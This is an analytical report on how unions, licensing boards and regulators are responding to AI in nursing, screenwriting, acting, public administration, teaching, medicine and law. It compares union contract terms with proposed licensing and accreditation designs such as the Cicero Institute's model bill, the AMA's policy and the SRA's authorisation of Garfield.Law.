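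Nurses seemed more favourable to AI in McKinsey's *The pulse of nurses' perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery*, where 64% said they wanted more AI tools in their work. Like the union, McKinsey has an interest in the subject, because it advises companies on adopting technology. In the union's survey, 60% of respondents did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when it introduced AI. Both findings can be true, because a nurse may want help with her paperwork and still distrust her employer's motives.

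The unions' concerns are partly about money. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) compares a virtual nurse that costs $9 an hour with a registered nurse who earns about $40. National Nurses United wants hospitals to hire more nurses instead, and cites research linking lower patient-to-nurse ratios to fewer deaths. That is a reasonable argument against replacing nurses, but not against a tool that saves nurses time while the hospital keeps all of them. In 2024 the union's president nevertheless called for an immediate pause on introducing AI anywhere in healthcare.

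Local negotiators have been more specific. At Munson Hospital in Michigan, a nurse on the bargaining committee gave the example of a badly fitted blood-pressure cuff whose reading goes into the patient's record unchecked. The hospital had not yet bought AI diagnostic or note-taking tools for nursing, and its chief nursing officer said AI could reduce the paperwork that burns nurses out, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026). The two sides reached a tentative agreement in June 2026 that the union says includes guardrails on AI. A rule that a nurse must confirm unusual readings would address the concern about unchecked errors while still letting AI reduce paperwork.

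Unions at the same employer can take different approaches. In April 2024 the California Nurses Association demonstrated against Kaiser Permanente's use of AI. A separate alliance of unions, representing about 62,000 Kaiser workers, spent more than 150 hours discussing the new technology with management. The hardest question was when workers should become involved. The unions wanted a role from the moment somebody defined the problem AI was supposed to solve. Managers replied that some plans were confidential and that many parts of the organisation made their own technology decisions.

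The two sides left the task force to work out how early involvement would happen. Their agreement also asks more than 3,500 existing teams of staff and managers to suggest uses for AI, so the unions will help spread its use. Kochan and colleagues admire the deal but warn that its success depends on giving seats to the executives who decide what to buy. They are not complete outsiders, since they observed the talks with both sides' permission and Kochan had advised the parties on how to involve workers in AI.

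Oregon instead protects professional titles. A law passed in 2025 forbids AI and other non-human entities to use titles such as "registered nurse". Unlike a union contract, it covers hospitals without a union, and it could stop a chatbot from misleading patients as the fake psychiatrist in Pennsylvania's lawsuit did. But a hospital could call the same $9-an-hour system a "virtual care assistant" without breaking this law, and then only the laws that reserve nursing tasks to nurses would restrict its use.

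### Writers and actors

Screenwriters and actors don't need a licence, so their unions are the main professional gatekeepers in film and television. Both groups went on strike in 2023, partly over AI.

In its 2023 contract, the Writers Guild of America won a rule that material written by AI doesn't count against a writer's pay or credit. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a first draft and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, it could have a program produce a poor draft and hire a writer to "rewrite" it for $40,000. With the rule, it has to pay as if the writer had started from nothing. Studios also can't force writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they receive came from AI.

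In its 2023 contract, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won performers the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital replica of them. This gives each actor a kind of veto over the use of her own likeness, but a studio could still cast a synthetic performer who resembles nobody in particular in her place. For synthetic performers of that kind, the contract mainly required studios to notify the union and bargain.

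The 2026 agreements went further. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, says SAG-AFTRA concentrated on likeness, voice and synthetic performances, and the writers on AI training and disclosure. The Directors Guild strengthened its members' creative authority over AI-generated footage and won more openness about studios' use of AI and the licensing of directors' work.

Disclosure matters because a union cannot file a grievance over something it doesn't know about. Readers could see the mistakes on Politico's homepage, but nobody can tell from a finished script whether a studio trained a model on a writer's earlier work. The studio holds the evidence, so a ban on such training would be almost impossible to enforce unless studios also had to disclose it.

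SAG-AFTRA has also negotiated with companies that don't employ its members. *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) reports that the union made a deal with the AI video app Sora to crack down on videos that imitate actors. Famous members and the threat of bad publicity probably helped. A union of hospital cleaners or case workers would have much less to offer an AI company in return.

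### Public employees

In January 2024 Pennsylvania began a trial of ChatGPT with 175 state employees. Steve Catanese, the president of SEIU Local 668, feared for the jobs of the roughly 10,000 state workers his union represents and asked for protections. In March 2025 the governor published a letter of commitments, and his administration signed a binding side letter with the union (Partnership on AI, *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*). Miller and Conti-Cook, who advised the union, add in *Bargaining Victory* (2025) that the agreement has no end date, defines a public worker as a person and includes monitoring for discrimination.

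By August 2026, with the agreement in place, more than 3,000 state employees were using AI and another 6,000 had enrolled in the required training. The state says it has not eliminated any jobs because of AI. Catanese told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the protections were not "fully guaranteed forever", but that almost no other public employees in the country had any.

A rule that humans must review AI output does not set a minimum number of reviewers. Employees in the trial reported saving an average of 95 minutes a day. If 100 case workers each saved that much of a 7.5-hour day, 79 could do the work that 100 did before. The state could then leave 21 posts empty as people retired and still have a person review all AI output. The public would be better off if the state kept all 100 workers and had them spend the saved time on difficult cases.

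A joint committee has already influenced COMPASS, Pennsylvania's website for benefit applications. Case workers suggested how AI could help them, and the state used their ideas when it updated the site, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania. The aims included processing applications faster and making fewer errors in food benefits. Comparing the error rate before and after the update would help measure the committee's value.

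The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, studied this agreement along with the Bank of Ireland's and one at Konecta Italia, a call-centre company. Its *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* concludes that unions can build on existing labour laws and older technology agreements, but need outside help to plan for job losses. Italian law requires employers to negotiate over some new technology, which gave the Konecta union an advantage that most American unions lack. The Partnership chose three successes, so its studies don't show how often unions fail to get such terms when they ask for them.

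Other public employers have offered less. In May 2026 the city of San José began its reply to a union proposal by describing its existing AI policy, which bans covert biometric identification and emotion analysis (*City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16*, 2026). An employer can usually change its own policy at any time, but if the same bans are in a union contract, it needs the union's consent to drop them while the contract lasts.

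Unions can also promise to help AI spread. Ireland's public-service agreement commits the parties to "cooperation with change", including the use of AI to deliver services, according to Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work*.

### The teachers' academy

In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.8 million members, set up the National Academy for AI Instruction with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies are contributing $23 million over five years to a training centre in New York City and free courses for teachers. The union said at the launch that it hoped to reach 400,000 teachers, which would mean about $58 of company funding per teacher.

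The union argues that AI is entering classrooms anyway, and that teachers who understand it can decide how to use it instead of having companies or administrators decide for them. Teachers in American Samoa gradually abandoned the televised lessons once they had the choice, which gives this argument some support. Teachers who know how a tool fails are also better able to write a useful contract clause about it.

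Critics reply that the union should have put its effort into bargaining with school districts. A district can agree to rules on who checks AI marking and whether a principal may use software to rate a teacher's lessons. A partnership with OpenAI can't settle either question, because OpenAI doesn't employ teachers. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), a national survey of union members, found that education was among the sectors where members were least likely to report contract terms on such tools. The survey predates the academy, so the academy didn't cause that gap, but the finding suggests that contract terms are where teachers most need help.

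Some teachers' unions have started to write contract terms on AI. Contract language from ISEA (2026), Iowa's largest teachers' union, includes a joint labour-management committee and defines transparency as openness about how an AI system reaches its decisions. A training course on AI could include a session on how to negotiate over it.

The academy may be worth more to the companies than $23 million because it introduces their products to teachers through an organisation that teachers trust. But a profession's approval is weaker evidence of quality when the product's makers pay for the training, even if every instructor is honest. The union could solve much of this problem by teaching competitors' products too and publishing the results of independent tests, including bad ones. The number of teachers trained would measure the academy's reach, and the product changes that the companies made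 at teachers' request would measure its influence.

### German works councils

German employees can get a say over AI without negotiating for it in a union contract. In most private workplaces with at least five employees, they can elect a works council, which represents the whole staff, is legally separate from any union and cannot call a strike. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

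The courts read this right broadly. It applies to software that can monitor people, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way, so it covers many workplace AI systems that record what each user does. Since 2021 the law has also assumed that a works council needs an outside expert whenever it has to assess AI, and the employer pays. An American union that wants its own expert usually has to pay for one or bargain for the money.

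A labour court in Hamburg set a limit on this right in January 2024. A company had let its staff use ChatGPT through a web browser with their private accounts. The works council tried to stop this and lost, because the employer could not see what employees did in those accounts and so could not use them for monitoring. The court did not have to assess the quality of ChatGPT's answers.

A German works council's power to block an AI system comes mainly from the system's threat to employees' privacy. A hospital's council could delay software that tracks how long each nurse spends with a patient, and demand rules on who sees the data. It would have a weaker claim against a diagnostic program that recorded nothing about the staff, even if the program often missed cancers. The council still has a right to information about planned uses of AI, and might raise its concerns that way.

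### Where a contract stops

Contracts are well suited to problems that workers can see and their employer controls, such as an unrealistic workload, secret monitoring or a careless launch like Politico's. But most American workers have no union contract, and many who do have one don't know what it says about technology. In Equitable Growth's survey of 1,634 union members in early 2025, about 38% reported at least one term on automated management or surveillance, and 42% did not know whether their contract had any. The most common term was advance notice, which 23% reported.

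A member who doesn't know about a clause is unlikely to notice when the employer breaks it. In the same survey, 34% of members disagreed that they had meaningful input into how their employer used technology. Members whose unions had prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to report a term on monitoring. Preparing to strike may have helped to win those terms, or stronger unions may be more likely both to prepare and to win them. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), based on a review of over 500 contracts, contains technology terms from more than 175 agreements that unions can copy.

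Union contracts don't cover customers' own use of AI. Politico's journalists can stop their employer from publishing unedited AI summaries, but readers can still ask a chatbot to summarise the news. Staff may also use AI that their employer has not approved. Kochan and colleagues recommend that Kaiser and its unions write rules for this, since a nurse who pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot creates a privacy risk that neither side agreed to.

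The public's interest can also conflict with the members' interest in their jobs. The University of California's ban on replacing the nurse's role would apply even if a trial found that patients did better with AI. Conversely, a dangerous tool may threaten nobody's job. Politico must give notice of a tool only if it affects journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. A similar clause in a hospital might never apply to a chatbot that answers patients' questions at night, when nobody answered them before. Patients would then have to rely on whoever regulates the chatbot, if anyone does. A union could bargain for notice of every AI tool that patients use, but it would be using its members' bargaining power on behalf of people who do not vote on the contract.

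## Proposed designs for professional oversight of AI

Unions have little reason to bargain over a chatbot that doesn't threaten jobs, even if it is dangerous. Several groups have therefore proposed ways to judge AI in professional work directly. Some would license the AI almost as if it were a clinician, and others would approve the firm that sells the service or the hospital that uses it. Every design must specify who decides, what evidence they need, who pays for harm, how to withdraw approval, and what happens when the developer updates the model.

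### Licensing AI as a clinician

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes that regulators license medical AI much as they license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Systems built on language models don't fit that process well because they can do many things. Responsibility is also unclear when one company builds the model, another adapts it for medicine and a third adds plug-ins.

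Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes how a licensing scheme for clinical AI would work. The AI would first have to pass tests of each skill it needs, like a doctor's board examinations. It would then go through a supervised pilot in accredited hospitals, like a residency. Its licence would list the functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital could allow fewer functions than the licence does, and could turn the model off.

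Ideally a new federal board would run the licensing scheme for clinical AI. The FDA could keep doing the initial assessment, so that developers would not have to apply in 50 states. State medical boards could handle discipline. Regulators could put an AI system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk functions, while developers would become liable for lower-risk work that the AI does more independently.

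Medical boards have a poor record of disciplining doctors, but they have been strict with outsiders, so they may be more willing to suspend an AI program than a fellow doctor. The liability rule is harder to defend because it makes the doctor liable for the most dangerous functions, even though experiments suggest that she would miss many of the AI's errors.

Under the proposal, developers would retest their AI every year with updated tests and report how it performs with patients. If a developer changes its model every two months, yearly testing covers only one version in six. Testing after every substantial change would be safer, but somebody would have to decide which changes are substantial.

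Journal editors Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the idea of licensing AI like clinicians "a clever thought experiment" in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They expected it would be hard to define who is responsible and to find regulators with enough expertise. A single national office would help with expertise, and Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have asked Congress to create one in the federal health department. They think licensing matters most for AI agents that plan and carry out tasks without supervision.

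### The Cicero Institute's model law

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a bill for states to copy. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac. The institute published version 2.0, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), in August and version 2.1, which has the same main terms, on 25 September.

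The bill would license companies as a new kind of healthcare provider. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what its AI does and how urgent the patient's condition is.

| Type of care | AI gives information | AI suggests what to do | AI acts and a clinician can step in | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | No licence | No licence | Licence if it orders drugs, tests or devices | Licence |
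| Chronic or not urgent | No licence | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Critical or time-sensitive | No licence | Licence if its advice replaces a clinician's judgement | Licence | Licence |

The Cicero Institute's summary of its bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, argues that consumer apps already reach patients "with zero oversight". A licence would bring AI into a system where companies carry insurance and patients can sue. This is a reasonable argument for licensing AI that treats people, but the table shows that the bill would not require a licence for many of those apps, such as one that suggests a change of diet or medicine to a person with stable diabetes.

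The director of the state's licensing agency would make the decisions, with advice from a nine-member board that the governor appoints and can dismiss. Four members would be clinicians, one would represent the public, and four would be experts in fields such as AI, ethics or patient safety. Any rule that materially restricts AI providers would need six votes and written findings of a risk to patients. The four experts could therefore block a safety rule that all the clinicians and the public member supported. Loosening a rule would not require six votes. The bill does not stop a governor from choosing the experts from AI companies, although a state's general ethics law might.

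A new company would receive a provisional licence, normally for two years. During that time, the director could limit where the company operates and how many patients it treats, or require doctors to review its decisions. To get a full licence, the AI would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". But limits on location and patient numbers would not apply to certain patients with a doctor's referral, including people who are severely ill or cannot get a timely appointment. This exemption covers patients who may gain the most from access to AI, including some whom its mistakes would harm most.

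The director would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and another 90 to decide. If the director missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional licence by swearing that it met the insurance, safety and other requirements. This licence would last 90 days or until the director made a decision, whichever came first. A company treating 500 patients a day could see 45,000 people in 90 days.

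The company would be liable for harm and would have to carry malpractice insurance. The bill gives the example of coverage of $1 million per claim and $3 million in total. Regulators would have to consider how many patients the AI treats, because a single faulty version could injure dozens of people. During the provisional period, the state would cap damages for pain and suffering unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse. Such caps fall hardest on children and retired people, who have little lost income to claim. The company's medical director would not automatically be liable for what the AI did.

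The director could suspend a licence if the AI's performance deteriorated. Every company would also need a closure plan that included transferring patient records within 72 hours, which could have helped SmileDirectClub's customers when that company shut down.

The company would have to keep a copy of each version of its software for two years so that investigators could replay a decision. However, the rule exempts parts that the company cannot access, such as another firm's general language model. In many products such a model will produce most of the answer, so the saved copy may not reproduce a mistake under investigation. The bill requires annual performance reports but does not expressly require a test before a new version is used to treat patients.

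Nonalgorithmic points out that the bill condemns protecting the professions' economic interests, yet its damages cap, voting rule and insurance terms protect the economic interests of AI companies. The bill does address a real problem, since licensing boards have often blocked competitors without good evidence. But it makes mistaken restrictions harder to adopt without reducing the risk of mistaken approvals.

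### The AMA's refusal

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. In a press release, the AMA distinguished the use of AI as a tool to support healthcare from the practice of medicine.

Some AMA members wanted a legal ban. The resolution *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) asked the AMA to write a model law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers", citing Cicero's bill and Utah's Doctronic pilot. In June, the AMA's delegates voted to lobby for laws under which AI tools would "be used at the direction of the treating physician" (*AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine*, 2026).

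The AMA's main reason is that medical decisions need a physician's judgement, with AI as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", as it said in June. The association also opposes calling physicians "providers" because the term can confuse patients about who is treating them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. Cicero's bill would apply that term to an AI company.

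The AMA's position is less absolute than the headline suggests. In October it published a framework for AI that takes on clinical functions, which makes the AI's authority depend on evidence at the outset and on continued performance afterwards. A footnote quoted by Nonalgorithmic defines licensing as permission "to operate in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". This is close to what Bressman and colleagues proposed, so much of the disagreement is about whether the law should treat the AI as a practitioner and who should supervise it.

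The AMA's standing policies on AI, which Tyroch reprints, favour physicians. Medical specialty societies would set the standards for AI in their own fields. Clinical decisions would generally need a "qualified human" who could step in, defined as a licensed physician able to provide the same service without AI. Nurse practitioners would not qualify, even though many states let them diagnose and prescribe on their own. Safety is a poor explanation for excluding a nurse practitioner who already does the same work competently without AI.

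The AMA makes a stronger case on liability. It wants developers of autonomous AI to carry insurance and pay for failures and wrong diagnoses, and it opposes payment for products whose contracts stop users from disclosing faults. These rules would benefit patients as well as doctors. The association's October brief would divide responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Hospitals would be responsible for how they deploy a tool, and physicians for the judgements they can meaningfully make.

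The American Medical Association (AMA) would leave much of product approval to the government and has called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI. Under its policy, developers should disclose how they check for deteriorating performance after an update. Disclosure helps a hospital decide whether to keep a tool, but it doesn't give the AMA power to withdraw one.

### Authorising the firm

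In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that delivers its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. At launch, a letter chasing payment cost as little as £2.

The SRA authorised the firm but did not license the model. Before doing so, it sought assurances that Garfield would check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and manage the risk of invented facts. The AI may not propose case law, because language models are prone to making it up, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as other firms. One of the founders planned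 to check every output at first and only a sample later.

This design makes liability unusually clear. A client whose court claim contains an error can pursue an insured law firm without working out which software company caused it. The SRA can add conditions to the firm's authorisation, revoke it or close the firm. However, the SRA's initial evidence was mostly about the firm's procedures, and it did not publish an error rate. Garfield is also responsible for checking its own updates, so clients depend on its solicitors to notice when a new model does worse.

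Debt recovery is a sensible area in which to try AI legal services because the documents are fairly standard and the sums are limited. Many small businesses would otherwise write off the debt, since a human lawyer could cost more than they are owed. When the Korean firm Daeryook Aju offered a free legal chatbot, its bar association began disciplinary proceedings. In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) is separate from the Law Society, which represents solicitors. This separation may have made it easier for the SRA to judge Garfield, an AI debt-recovery service, as a service to clients instead of as competition for solicitors.

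### Accrediting the hospital

The American College of Radiology, a professional association, launched a programme in 2024 that recognises hospitals and clinics for using AI responsibly. A participating site chooses its own AI tools, sets up a group to oversee them, keeps a list of them, tests them before use and monitors their results.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance, described in Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, is voluntary, but it could become much more powerful if the commission made it a condition of ordinary accreditation, which many hospitals rely on to qualify for Medicare payments.

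Accreditors can examine local conditions that a licence for the software would miss. The same X-ray program may work worse with an older scanner, or with a radiologist who has two minutes per image. But one hospital sees too few serious cases to measure rare errors. Suppose it sees 20 patients with lung cancer each year. A program that catches 90% of cancers would find about 18, and one that catches 80% about 16, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Across 100 such hospitals, the totals would be about 1,800 and 1,600, and the difference would be obvious. The college's national registry pools results in this way, and may be more valuable than the recognition itself.

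Accreditation leaves liability where it was, mainly with the hospital and its doctors. A hospital can switch off a tool immediately. The college can withdraw its recognition, but accreditation is voluntary, so this does not force the hospital to stop using the tool. The hospital can retest a tool after an update only if the developer tells it about the change. A purchase contract could require this notice.

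### Government trials with a seat for the profession

In Utah's sandbox, a government office runs each trial and can cancel it, medical experts advise, and the company carries the malpractice insurance. The trials produce evidence from real patients, which is more relevant than an examination score. Bressman (2026), a leading advocate of licensing AI, nevertheless called the Doctronic pilot "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*.

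Trials could handle updates better than the other designs if the office sent a changed system back to the first stage. Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not clearly require this.

The profession's role is harder to design because doctors with a veto may use it to protect their own work, while officials can ignore doctors who only advise, as Utah's did at first. One compromise would require the office to answer the medical board's objections in writing before a trial moves to its next stage. Doctors could then delay the trial long enough to expose a danger, but they could not stop it indefinitely.

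### Whom the public trusts

The professions cite public support for giving licensing boards a role in AI. Moseley reports in *Survey* that 72% of 1,200 US voters surveyed saw boards as critical to public safety. The Alliance for Responsible Professional Licensing, which represents licensed professions, commissioned the survey, and Moseley writes for a company that sells software to licensing agencies.

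If the voters were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points, so sampling error is not the main concern. The 72% figure measures general support for boards and does not show whether the same people would prefer a medical board to the FDA, or would still want the board to decide if most of its members competed with the AI.

Surveys suggest that people trust some professionals much more than the institutions governing AI. In a Gallup poll in late 2024, 76% of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of nurses highly, compared with 53% for doctors and fewer than 20% for lawyers. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and a similar share doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. Neither survey asked about licensing boards, and patients may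 trust their own doctor without knowing that a board exists.

People's objections to AI also depend on the occupation. The researchers Simon Friis and James Riley asked Americans about 940 occupations in *Performance or Principle* (2025). Respondents supported automating about 30% of them with the AI available at the time, and 58% if AI outperformed people at a lower cost. They considered about 12% of occupations, including therapy, caregiving and religious leadership, off-limits however well AI performed.

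For most occupations, people seem to want evidence that the AI works, which a good licensing scheme could provide. Therapy is different because the objection to AI is moral, and better results would not answer it. A legislature is better suited to settle that objection than a licensing board, whose members are supposed to be experts in therapy and have no special authority over which work society should reserve for humans.

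### Repairs to the conflict of interest

A professional body that approves AI may have a conflict of interest, because the AI could compete with the body's own members. Reformers have proposed several measures to limit this conflict, and these measures work better together than alone.

- Lay majorities take the deciding votes away from practitioners. English legal regulators already have boards on which lay members outnumber lawyers. But lay members often depend on professionals to explain the evidence, and developers can court them too. Independent technical advisers would help, provided they have no financial ties to either side.
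- Active state supervision lets an official review and veto a board's decisions. Since the North Carolina dental ruling, boards controlled by practitioners have needed it for antitrust immunity. An overworked official may approve everything, and one whose job is to attract AI companies has a different conflict of interest.
- Published reasons make it easier to compare how a board treats outsiders and members. They also give the developer a chance to produce the missing evidence. A board can still find a respectable reason for a decision that it made to protect fees, so outsiders need access to the data as well.
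- Deadlines stop a board from killing a product by never deciding. They are risky when a regulator is short of staff. If one reviewer needs four weeks per application, she can finish about three in 90 days. Under Cicero's rule, if ten companies applied at once, up to seven could start treating patients without a decision. A safer default would admit them only to a small trial in which clinicians approved every case.
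- Appeals let a company challenge a refusal before somebody outside the profession. Companies can afford to appeal, but patients rarely challenge an approval, so appeals alone push regulators towards saying yes. Patient groups should be able to appeal too. Judges also need a standard that makes them look at the safety evidence, which South Carolina's court did not have to do for online eye tests.
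- Sunset dates end a rule or a board unless legislators renew it, which matters because states rarely repeal licensing laws. The review beforehand can uncover problems. In Alabama, Moseley reports, one found that the pharmacy board had recorded fines as miscellaneous income. The drawback is that practitioners are likely to dominate the renewal hearing, and a useful safety rule can lapse because nobody defended it.

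These reforms should apply equally to approvals and refusals. If a board needs two-thirds of the votes to restrict an AI system, it should need the same majority to remove a protection. Otherwise the voting rule favours one side before anyone has seen the evidence.

### What the designs cannot reach

All these designs need people who can test AI, and licensing boards have few of them. A national body could hire one team of engineers and statisticians, whereas 50 state boards would compete with one another for such staff. Cicero expects application fees to eventually fund the regulator it proposes. If a state needed $600,000 a year for technical staff and ten companies applied, each would owe $60,000, which a large developer could easily pay but a small one might not. That would strengthen the large firms that Pasquale worries about.

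State and occupational boundaries also fit general-purpose AI poorly. A worker who asks a chatbot about an injury may need advice on treatment, compensation and tax in the same conversation. If three boards in each state claimed part of that conversation, the developer would face 150 regulators. Cicero would reduce this burden by generally requiring each state to accept a similar licence from another state. A company could then get its first licence in the most lenient state, and regulators elsewhere would have to accept it unless they could show that the first state's rules were materially weaker or had another ground for refusal.

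Professional bodies also have little influence over how developers train general models. A medical board can stop doctors from using a model, and the SRA can stop Garfield, but neither can order a model's developer to change its training data. The developer may not know that a clinic depends on the current version. Large hospital groups could demand advance notice of changes as a condition of buying, though a developer with a billion users might refuse.

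None of the designs does much about the advice people get from general chatbots at home. The AMA's policy is that clinicians should be ready to counsel patients about inaccurate AI advice, but this helps only patients who see a clinician and mention the chatbot.
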